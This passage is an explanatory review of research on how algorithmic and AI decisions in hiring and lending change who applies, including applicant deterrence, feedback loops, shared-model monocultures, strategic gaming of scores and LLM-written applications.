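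The paper describes the effect of AI as stronger for women, but the declines for women and men differ by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance given the reported p-values. Willingness to compete mattered more than gender. Before the application stage, participants had chosen between a fixed payment per correct answer and a winner-takes-all tournament. Most of the decline in applications came from people who had avoided the tournament. Among men who had chosen it, application rates barely changed across the four arrangements.

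The researchers scored every application, including those of people who stayed out, to see whom an employer would have missed. GPT alone rated women who had avoided the tournament higher than any other subgroup, yet only 19% of these women applied when GPT alone decided.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found that women were more likely to complete a job interview, and men less likely, when told that AI would evaluate their answers. The researchers advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five written interview questions. They told a random subset that AI would evaluate the answers and the rest that a hiring team would. With a hiring team, 51.6% of women and 60.4% of men completed the interview. With AI, the completion rate was 18 percentage points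 higher for women and 13 points lower for men. Women made up 29% of the people who finished under AI and 22% under the hiring team, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Only about 24% of the 726 were women, so the estimate for women rests on fewer than 180 people. The researchers found no change in the qualifications or AI scores of those who completed the interview.

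In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 507 people who worked in tech, most with hiring experience, to evaluate the same applicants. Each evaluator rated two men and two women out of 100. Evaluators who saw applicants' names gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names. When evaluators saw both the names and each applicant's AI score, men averaged 1.1 points more than women, a difference that was not statistically significant.

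The change in the average gap between women's and men's ratings is smaller than its margin of error, so on its own it is weak evidence that the AI scores reduced bias. The results for the top candidates are more convincing. After controlling for qualifications, the 90th percentile of women's ratings was 3.0 points below men's without AI scores and 4.6 points above with them. Using AI at both stages raised women's representation at the 90th percentile of all evaluated applicants by 160%, because more women completed applications and the best of them received higher ratings.

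A third experiment looked at an earlier step, when a person first hears of a job. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed 4,534 students at a US university to recommend one of eight short-term jobs. Some emails said that an AI algorithm had matched the student to the job, some said that the employer had, and some gave no source. Both statements were true, since employers chose the keywords that the system looked for in students' LinkedIn profiles. Overall, 8.2% of students clicked on the job. Naming AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with naming no source, while naming the employer made almost no difference. The drop was 4.8 points among students outside science and engineering, but that was not significantly different from the effect among science and engineering students. The experiment measured clicks, so it can't show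 how many students would have applied.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | applications | −4.6 points | −3.2 points | −3.9 points |
| Avery and colleagues | completed interviews | +18 points | −13 points | −6 points (not significant) |
| Bana and Boudreau | clicks on a job | | | −2.3 points |

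Interest in the job fell in all three experiments when the researchers mentioned AI, although the fall in the web developer experiment could be due to chance. Men responded negatively in both experiments that reported results by sex. The results for women differed, most likely because of what they expected from human evaluators.

Avery and colleagues surveyed 129 people working in tech in the United States. Women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a human hiring team than from AI, while men expected about as much bias from one as from the other. Three-quarters of the people interested in the web developer job were men, so women had some reason to worry about a human panel. In the British experiment, the task was arithmetic and the human judge was a stranger recruited online. Whether the evaluator knew a candidate's gender had no detectable effect on application rates. If women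 in that experiment didn't expect human bias, they had no fairness advantage from AI to offset their dislike of it.

Applicants' beliefs about the particular AI tool also affect whether they apply. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe work by Ip (2025), in which awareness of possible gender bias in an algorithm deterred qualified women from applying and a gender-blind algorithm brought them back. AI may therefore encourage women to apply in one industry and discourage them in another, depending on whether they trust the AI or human evaluators less.

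Expected competition could explain why men also withdrew. Both men and women in the tech survey thought more people would compete for a job if AI evaluated applicants. Bana and Boudreau suggest a similar reason for their result: an algorithm can easily recommend a job to thousands of people, so a student learns less about their chances from its recommendation than from an employer's. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from distrust of algorithms.

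The experiments also differed in what people had to do or give up to apply. Candidates for the web developer job had already expressed interest and only had to answer five questions, whereas British participants gave up a guaranteed £4. The AI systems came from different periods too. One was a specialised interview-scoring tool used in 2021–22, and the other was a general-purpose chatbot. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

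All three experiments tested what people do when they know AI is involved, but none tested what they do after it rejects them. The web developer candidates had just heard they were through to the next round, the students had received a recommendation, and the British participants got no feedback before deciding. The closest evidence is a survey cited by Avery and colleagues, in which Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) asked students to imagine being rejected by a university that used AI in admissions. Students who thought AI was fairer than human decision-makers were less likely to say they would avoid such universities afterwards. This was a correlation between opinions about a hypothetical rejection, so it gives little idea of what people do after a real one.

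If candidates react only to an employer's announcement that it uses AI, the applicant pool may change once, and replacing the model won't undo that change. A feedback loop requires candidates to respond to the model's decisions, so that each retrained model changes the pool again.

### Borrowers who expect a refusal

Surveys of borrowers come closer to measuring that response. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks a sample of US consumers every four months about applying for credit. It classifies people as discouraged borrowers if they needed credit but didn't apply because they expected a refusal. They averaged 6.5% of respondents in 2022 and 5.2% in 2023, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). The share reached 8.5% in February 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported as the highest since the survey began in 2013. EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* (2025)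 gives 7.2% for June 2025 and 8% for October.

The survey doesn't establish how many of these people would have got the loan, or would have repaid it.

Between June and October 2025, the share of applicants who reported a rejection in the past year also rose, from 23.1% to 24.8%. This is consistent with rejections discouraging applications, but two data points are little evidence, and a weak economy could raise both numbers.

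The trend reversed sharply in 2026. The rejection rate was 15.9% in February, the lowest since June 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *US credit applications hit four year high as families seek higher limits* (2026). The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) reports a rate of 16.1% in June, and more people had applied for credit over the past year than at any time since October 2021. The June summary doesn't give the share of discouraged borrowers. The rejection rate fell surprisingly fast between October and February, since each survey asks about the past twelve months and the two surveys had eight of those months in common. Some of the fall may be sampling error.

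Consumers' expectations seem to have lagged behind lenders' actual decisions. *Credit Access Concerns Persist* (2026), from AFSA, a US trade association for lenders, reports that in February people thought a rejection more likely than before, even though actual rejections had dropped. By June they thought it less likely for every type of credit. If beliefs lag in this way, a lender that corrects an overly strict model may have to wait before the people it discouraged return. But this inference rests on a single episode, and the survey doesn't separate human from automated decisions.

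### How a badly served group shrinks

Discouragement becomes a feedback loop if the loss of applicants makes the next model worse for the people who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) set out the best-known model of this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They had in mind services such as speech recognition, where non-native speakers may give up on a system that keeps misunderstanding them. The process has four steps:

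1. A developer fits one model to everyone by minimising the average error, so a larger group has more influence on the result.
2. The model makes more errors on the smaller group.
3. A larger fraction of the smaller group leaves.
4. The next training set contains fewer of its members, so the next model fits them even less well.

If λ_k(t) is the expected number of people from group k in round t, the model is

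λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) × ν(R_k(θ_t)) + b_k

Here R_k(θ_t) is the current model's average error on the group, ν is the fraction of people who stay at that level of error, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the error rises.

In an invented example, 10% of each group leaves every round for reasons unrelated to the predictions. Poor predictions cause a further fraction to leave, equal to the square of the other group's share of the pool. A group that makes up a third of the pool therefore loses an extra 44% (two-thirds squared). Each group also gains 100 newcomers per round.

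| Round | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 | 416 | 191 | 31% |
| 5 | 492 | 158 | 24% |
| 10 | 600 | 134 | 18% |
| Long run | 887 | 113 | 11% |

Group B shrinks even though as many new people arrive from it as from group A. If both groups had started with 286 members, they would have stayed equal until chance made one slightly smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that minimising average error can be unstable in this way, so a model that begins by treating groups equally can become unfair.

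Unlike in speech recognition, some errors in lending please the applicant. A person who gets a loan they can't repay has no immediate reason to stay away, while one whom the lender correctly rejects may never return. Whether applicants leave a lender's pool is therefore likely to depend more on rejections than on errors. Even under a perfectly accurate model, the number of applicants from a group with a high true default rate could shrink.

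*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang et al., 2019) studies a broader range of ways people arrive and leave. It shows that some groups can disappear from the pool entirely, even when the decision-maker follows a common fairness rule.

Whether a group disappears or only shrinks depends largely on how many newcomers apply. In the example, 100 arrivals per round keep group B from vanishing. For a lender, newcomers would include young adults and recent immigrants, whom it has never rejected. But if they hear from friends and relatives that applications like theirs fail, fewer will apply, which lowers b_k. The equation holds b_k constant, so it would then underestimate how far the group shrinks.

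## What happens when rejected applicants apply again elsewhere?

A rejected applicant may stop applying, like the discouraged borrowers in the previous section, or try another lender. Those who try again join the second lender's applicant pool, so that pool depends partly on the first lender's model. The second lender often can't tell them apart from new applicants. *Searching for Approval* (2024), by Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, explains that credit bureaus in the US mortgage market don't tell lenders about a borrower's recent applications, because borrowers should be free to shop around.

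### A second bank's applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, and half of them are good risks. The bank's test accepts 80% of good risks and 40% of bad ones, so it makes 600 loans, 400 of them to good risks. Of the 400 people it rejects, 100 (25%) are good risks. All 400 then apply to a second bank, which also has 1,000 new applicants like the first bank's. Good risks make up only 43% of the second bank's applicants (600 of 1,400).

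The second bank's results depend on whether its test makes the same mistakes as the first bank's. The table assumes both tests are equally accurate. An independent test makes errors unrelated to the first bank's, so a good risk whom the first bank rejected still has an 80% chance of passing.

| Second bank's applicants | Good risks accepted | Bad risks accepted | Good share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
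| New applicants only | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| First bank's rejects, independent test | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Both groups, independent test | 480 | 320 | 60% |
| Both groups, same test and same data | 400 | 200 | 67% |

If the second bank uses its own test, it lends to 80 of the 100 good risks whom the first bank wrongly rejected, but also to 120 bad ones. If it uses the first bank's test and the same data, it rejects all 400 applicants again, which avoids the 120 bad loans but also denies loans to the 80 good risks.

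If a good loan earns $500 and a bad one loses $500, the second bank makes $100,000 on its new applicants and loses $20,000 on the first bank's rejects. Because its records don't separate the two groups, the second bank sees only that 60% of the people who pass its test are good risks, instead of the expected 67%. The first bank's model caused this drop, which is an example of concept shift.

The first bank could learn something by tracing these loans, as Upstart did for its past applicants. But 40% of the rejects with loans would be good risks, compared with 25% of all 400, because the second bank's test picked out the better ones. If both banks used the same test, the second would also reject all 400, and there would be no loans to trace.

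### Why more lenders can mean riskier borrowers

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) set out the standard model of this problem. Several banks give applicants imperfect, independent tests and announce the interest rates they will charge those who pass. Each additional bank gives applicants another chance to pass a test, so more people get loans and the average borrower becomes less creditworthy.

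Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, works out the case in which people apply to one bank after another until they get a loan or run out of banks. If a test accepts a good risk with probability a and a bad risk with probability b, the shares who end up with a loan from one of n banks are

good risks: 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

bad risks: 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, as in the example, 1,000 people fare as follows.

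| Banks | Good risks with a loan | Bad risks with a loan | Bad share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 480 | 320 | 40% |
| 3 | 496 | 392 | 44% |
| 5 | 500 | 461 | 48% |
| 10 | 500 | 497 | 50% |

With ten banks, almost everyone gets a loan eventually, so the tests hardly affect who gets one. Real markets probably don't get that far because, as Shaffer points out, applying takes time and money and people give up after enough rejections.

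Economists call the lender's problem a winner's curse. The term comes from auctions. If several companies bid on land based on their estimates of how much oil lies under it, the highest bidder is probably the one that overestimated most. A bank that lends to someone its competitors turned down may have approved the loan only because it overestimated the applicant's chance of repaying.

The curse also arises when people apply to several banks at once. Suppose all 1,000 people apply to two banks and take the cheaper offer. The bank with the slightly lower interest rate lends to everyone who passes its test, and 67% of them are good risks. The other bank gets the 200 people who passed its test but failed its competitor's, and only 40% of those are good risks. Broecker shows that when all banks charge the same rate, each has a reason to undercut the others, because a lower rate improves the quality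 of its borrowers.

### Evidence from banks and online lenders

Shaffer looked for the winner's curse among new banks. When a bank opens, its applicants should include a backlog of people whom every existing local bank has rejected. Shaffer measured the share of lending that each bank wrote off as uncollectable, after recoveries, using about 475,000 quarterly observations covering all US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995.

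In their first year, new banks wrote off less than mature ones, presumably because loans take time to fail. In years three to six they wrote off roughly twice as much, and in years seven to nine between 37% and 56% more. By the tenth year the difference was no longer statistically significant. Inexperienced lending could also produce this pattern, though Shaffer considers this unlikely because regulators require a new bank to have experienced people in key positions. A new bank might also lower its standards to win customers. Write-offs alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

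A second test compared about 2,900 established banks in more than 300 US metropolitan areas in 1990. Write-offs were higher where there were more banks, and an extra bank mattered more in a small market than in a large one, as the theory predicts. The relationship held for commercial loans but not for consumer loans. One reason Shaffer suggests is that consumer lenders all use the same credit bureaus, which makes their decisions more alike. If so, consumer lending was already closer to the shared-test case in 1990.

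Agarwal and colleagues studied 1.3 million US mortgages issued between 2001 and 2011, using the number of credit checks on each borrower to measure how many lenders the borrower had approached. Borrowers with more checks were more likely to default, even after allowing for the characteristics that lenders could see. In a separate set of 3.26 million applications, people with more checks were less likely to be approved.

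Borrowers with many credit checks generally paid higher rates, even though shopping around should help people find cheaper loans. The exception was a group with almost no risk of rejection, in which borrowers who searched more paid lower rates. This suggests that many frequent searchers in the wider market were people lenders kept rejecting.

Rejections by some lenders can also raise prices at others. A borrower who expects the next lender to reject them has good reason to accept an expensive offer, so lenders can charge more. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if half the lenders in a region rejected a group of borrowers at twice the rate of the other half, average mortgage rates would rise by 0.29 percentage points. The group would pay more even at lenders that treated it fairly.

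The most direct test involves two lenders that set their interest rates by algorithm. Carmichael (2017), in *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market*, compared borrowers from Prosper, a US online lender, who had been rejected by its larger competitor LendingClub with those who had not. Neither company published names, so Carmichael looked for applications made to both on the same day, from the same small town and with the same length of employment, and found 192 matches. Repeating the search with dates about 30 days apart produced an average of four, so nearly all of the 192 were probably pairs of applications from the same person.

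Among borrowers who received the same contract from Prosper, those whom LendingClub had rejected were about twice as likely to default. The sample was small, and the standard error implies a 95% range of about 1.2 to 3.1 times. On a typical loan at 19% interest, a difference this large changed the expected return from a 7% gain to a 6% loss. LendingClub's algorithm had evidently detected a default risk that Prosper's missed.

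The effect on Prosper's whole business was modest, because only 2–3% of its borrowers had been rejected by LendingClub. Carmichael estimates that these borrowers reduced Prosper's average annual return by 0.25 percentage points overall, but by 2.5 points on loans at around 30% interest. Prosper had other competitors as well, so the combined effect of all their rejections was probably larger.

*Fintech Borrowers* (Di Maggio and Yao, 2019) also found that people who borrowed from online lenders defaulted more than similar people who borrowed from traditional ones. A winner's curse would explain this, but so would looser standards at the online lenders.

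In the worked example, all 400 rejected people applied again. In practice, some rejected people are more likely to reapply than others. Caglayan, Talavera and colleagues (2020), in *What does not kill us makes us stronger*, examined half a million records from a Chinese online lending platform and found that people were more likely to reapply if they had better credit scores or would accept a higher interest rate. Women and more educated applicants were less likely to try again. If people behave the same way when they switch lenders, those who reapply may be safer borrowers than rejected applicants as a whole, and the second lender's losses may be smaller than in the example.

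### When lenders or employers share a test

A shared test protects lenders from one another's rejects even if it is not very accurate. In Shaffer's example of a market with 20 banks, a shared test that is right only 53% of the time would produce the same rate of loan losses as independent tests that are each right 90% of the time.

Such a test would also turn away nearly half of all good risks, so banks that care about profit may want a more accurate one. The accuracy they need depends on the borrowers. If 80% are good risks and bad ones repay only half of their loans, a shared test that is right 53.5% of the time is as profitable as the independent tests. If 90% are good risks and bad ones repay 80% of their loans, the shared test has to be right 89.7% of the time to match them. Shaffer concludes that shared tests should appeal to banks most during a recession.

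Critics of shared hiring models worry that if one employer's model rejects an applicant, every other employer will too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether employers share a ranking or each have their own. They also argue that one rejection doesn't guarantee another. Once the top candidate takes the first job and leaves the market, the runner-up is at the top of the shared list for the second.

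This argument is much weaker for loans. A lender accepts anyone above its threshold, so the number of loans isn't fixed. In the worked example, the second bank made 800 loans with its own test and 600 with the shared one, and no other applicants got loans in place of the missing 200 borrowers.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a model can change which applicants get no job. Hedden and Raghavan find that it can make the exclusion of a whole social group either more or less likely. When every available model is extremely biased against some group, employers who share one are certain to shut out a group, while employers using a mixture might not. Sharing a model guarantees that no group is shut out if none of the models is that biased, though a mixture could still exclude one by chance. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality may grow if employers'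 rankings agree more closely about one group than about another.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a shared hiring system. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the company's models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position.

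pymetrics built its models by comparing an employer's current staff with other people who had played the games. The employer chose at least 50 people already doing the job, and their results served as examples of what to look for. The examples of what to avoid were random profiles from the pymetrics database. The model therefore learned how to recognise people who resembled existing staff, which is not the same as predicting who would do the job well. The positive examples left out everyone whom the employer had turned down, and some of the random profiles may have belonged to people who would have excelled. What happens when an employer retrains on staff whom an earlier model helped to select is a matter for a later section.

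Pymetrics let candidates play its games only once every 330 days and reused their results for any other position they applied to in that time. Twelve of the games were the same for every job. One poor performance could therefore count against a candidate at several employers for most of a year. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same model, so the few people who applied to both got identical scores.

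Most people applied only once. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. Only 522 people applied to ten, and 4% of them, about 20 people, received none.

If each application had independently faced the average 42% chance of rejection, only about 3% of people applying to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, and 0.02% of people applying to ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found significantly more people rejected from every position than independent decisions would produce.

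That excess doesn't measure the harm from sharing a vendor, because weaker candidates tend to fail everywhere, even when employers judge them separately. In the banking example, the average chance of rejection is 40%, so if ten banks' decisions were unrelated, about 0.01% of applicants would be rejected by all ten. But a bad risk fails each test 60% of the time, so even with completely independent tests, about 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all ten, nearly 30 times as many.

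Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Those companies probably used different screening methods, so the contrast is consistent with harm from a shared vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious candidates to be about equally appealing, whereas real candidates differ in ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were.

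For the study, pymetrics also scored a random sample of past applicants for jobs they hadn't applied for. The scoring worked for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone got recommendations from at least 52 of the models, or 11%. So the models were far from identical, and someone with no recommendations for the jobs they had applied for could in principle have got one by applying more widely.

However, applicants might have needed many attempts to avoid being rejected everywhere. For each person, the researchers considered only models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications, as a rough guide to the jobs that person might realistically want. To bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have needed about 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Only 19 of the 3.4 million people in the data applied to 20 or more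 positions.

These figures describe recommendations, not final hiring decisions. An employer could interview someone the model hadn't recommended, although Bommasani and colleagues think this was unlikely because positions averaged 2,404 applications. A recommendation also didn't guarantee an interview. The data end in 2022 and come from a single vendor that assessed applicants with games, so tools that read résumés may behave differently.

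### Racial disparities in the pymetrics data

Under US guidelines, a hiring process has adverse impact on a group if that group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. None of these gaps is large enough to count as adverse impact, and pymetrics had published a similar result.

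The guidelines apply to each job separately, though, and when results are pooled across jobs, a model that favours a group for one job can offset a model that disfavours it for another. Bommasani and colleagues examined positions one at a time and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them and against Asian applicants in 5.3%.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
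| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The researchers believe the true totals are higher, because only 40% of applicants stated their race and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had done so. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

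The result is surprising because pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from each model before using it. Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the company had looked like an example of best practice. Applicants for a job may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model, and a model can treat groups equally in one set of people and unequally in another. The researchers couldn't see enough of how pymetrics developed its models to test this explanation.

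## How do applicants change themselves to be accepted?

Applicants can change something about themselves after a rejection, or before they first apply if they hear what a lender or employer looks for. Researchers call the change gaming if it only raises the applicant's score, and improvement if it also makes a good outcome more likely. The new features look the same either way, so the difference shows only after acceptance, when the borrower repays or the new employee starts work.

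### Two ways to raise the same feature

Lenders in East Africa offer small loans by phone and often score people on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named wanting a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account.

Suppose a lender scores 200 people on their savings. Half have high balances and repay 90% of the time, and half have low balances and repay 60% of the time. Then 50 typical low-balance people raise their balances. If they borrow the money from a cousin for a week, they are as risky as before, but if they save it from their wages, having money in reserve may make them as reliable as the people who already had high balances.

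*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives a hiring example based on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Frequent activity there suggests skill, but software tools can also generate it. Suppose that 80 of 100 active candidates can do a job, compared with 40 of 100 inactive ones. Suppose also that 50 typical inactive candidates become active, either by running such a tool or by learning to program well.

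| | Before | After gaming | After improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High balance: share who repay | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Low balance: share who repay | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Active on GitHub: share who can do the job | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Inactive on GitHub: share who can do the job | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Gaming weakens the relation that a retrained model learns, as when applicants opened extra accounts to make their credit files look long, while improvement preserves it. Gaming also harms people who had the savings or the skill all along. If the lender requires an 85% chance of repayment, it now rejects everyone with a high balance, including the 100 who would repay at the old rate.

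Unlike a wrongful rejection, gaming does at least leave evidence, because the lender sees the people it accepted default.

### The basic model of strategic applicants

Hardt and colleagues (2016) gave the standard account in *Strategic Classification*. In its simplest form:

1. The lender publishes a rule f, with f(x) = 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
2. An applicant whose natural features are x presents features x′ instead, chosen to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1, and c is the cost of the change.
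3. The lender decides on the basis of x′, but whether the applicant repays still depends on x.

Every change in this model is therefore gaming. Suppose the lender wants to accept people with a natural score of at least 60, and each extra point costs an applicant a tenth of what the loan is worth to them. Applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points to get the loan, so a lender that sets the threshold at 60 will accept everyone whose natural score is 50 or more.

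A lender that expects applicants to raise their scores can set the threshold at 70 and still accept exactly the people it wanted, those with natural scores of at least 60. But everyone with a natural score between 60 and 70 then has to pay to raise it to 70, even though the lender already wanted to accept them. An applicant at 60 spends as much to reach 70 as the loan is worth to them.

Raising the threshold works less well if some applicants can game their scores more easily than others, because no single threshold is then correct for both groups. Applicants who need half as much money or effort per point can add 20 points rather than 10, so a threshold of 70 admits those with natural scores as low as 50. A threshold of 80 would admit them only if their natural scores were at least 60, but it would keep out everyone else with a natural score below 70.

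Choosing a rule is also computationally hard when the lender uses many features. As Björkegren and colleagues explain, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is intractable in general, but also gave an efficient method that works under certain assumptions about how hard it is for applicants to change their features.

### Paying Kenyans to game an algorithm

To measure these costs, Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app like those of digital lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as how many texts a person sent. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants small rewards instead.

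The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. With one behaviour, this gives

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + β / c

where β is the reward for each extra unit of the behaviour and c reflects how costly it is to change. If everyone had the same c, everyone would shift by the same amount, and the lender could simply subtract it. Prediction suffers because people differ. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

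In the first weeks, the app did not pay for particular behaviour, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. It then offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The rewards had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours, although the estimate for texts was imprecise. The researchers used these estimates to build "strategy-robust" rules, which predicted the outcome from how they expected people to behave after gaming the rules. These rules therefore tended to rely less on behaviour that was easy to change.

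In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Making more calls that week would not raise anyone's actual income, so any change in phone use in response to the offer was gaming. Only some participants saw the formula. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

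| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. A lender that switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula would have seen error rise by only about 9%. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant for all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a rule than of how much accuracy a working credit score would lose.

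Secrecy seemed to protect the rules mainly because participants guessed badly. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. People asked to imitate them without seeing the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though these changes could have been due to chance. Borrowers with more time, and more money at stake, may learn the rules. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

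Ordinary borrowers also adapt. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, describes people who change SIM cards or pay off one digital loan with another. Lenders have responded to defaults by relying more on algorithmic scores and adding new kinds of data to them, which gives borrowers more kinds of behaviour to adjust.

### When AI writes the application

A feature can be useful to an employer even if candidates produce it only to impress. Writing a cover letter for a particular job doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but if able candidates find it easier to write a good one, they will do it more often, and the letter will help to identify them. Economists call this a costly signal, following work by Michael Spence in 1973. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study,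 that manipulation can likewise improve an algorithm's predictions when the people the decision-maker wants find it easiest.

The signal depends on effort, and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, have removed most of that effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the effect on Freelancer.com, where workers around the world bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. The data covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used an LLM to grade how closely each proposal matched the job description, and they didn't count text as tailored if the worker had copied it from another of their own proposals.

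Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took longer to write, and the workers who sent them were more likely to complete the job. After the release, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time to write.

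Over the same period, the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, so employers may simply have read each one less carefully. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more, and employers who can't recognise ability have more reason to choose on price. The simulation didn't include new ways of judging applicants, such as a short test, so it may overstate the lasting effect.

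The loss of this signal has features of both shifts that a model causes and shifts that come from outside. Employers' preference for tailored letters gave workers a reason to produce them, but an outside technology removed the effort of writing them. A hiring model trained on records from 2021 would keep favoring tailored letters until the employer retrained it on newer records.

Employers then need a substitute for the letter. The obvious one is a worker's ratings from past jobs, but only people who have already been hired have ratings. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. An employer that relies on ratings could therefore shut out newcomers and still learn little about the other applicants.

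AI help with writing isn't always misleading. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports a field experiment in a large online labour market and contrasts two reasons why good writing might matter. It might signal ability, in which case AI help makes the signal less reliable. Or it might make a candidate's real skills easier to see, in which case the help benefits the employer too. Both could be true, with spelling corrections mostly making skills easier to see and letters written entirely by AI mostly destroying the signal of ability.

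Employers also increasingly use LLMs to read applications, and these LLMs may prefer their own style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several LLMs write their own versions. When the LLMs then acted as screeners, most preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. Preferences between two AI-written versions were less consistent.

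In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same LLM the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing by 17% to 63%. The tests used GPT-4o and other models of that generation, so the size of the effect in current systems could be quite different.

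If such a preference affects real shortlists, retraining may not remove it, because the employer will have hired few people with human-written résumés. Candidates who learned which tool worked would also switch to it, so fewer human-written résumés would arrive.

### Why a group that expects rejection may stop investing

Improvement usually takes longer than gaming, and people have to pay for it before they know whether it will work. Those who expect rejection whatever they do have little reason to start. Coate and Loury (1993) showed, in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, that this can keep two identical groups apart indefinitely. In their model an employer decides whom to place in a demanding, better-paid job. The argument runs as follows:

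1. People decide whether to train for the job. Training costs some people more than others, but the spread of costs is the same in both groups.
2. The employer can't see who trained. It sees only an imperfect test result and the person's group.
3. If the employer believes that few people in a group have trained, it puts a mediocre result down to lack of skill and demands a better one.
4. The higher standard means that training adds less to a person's chance of getting the job, so fewer people in the group find it worth the cost.
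5. Few of them are then qualified, just as the employer believed.

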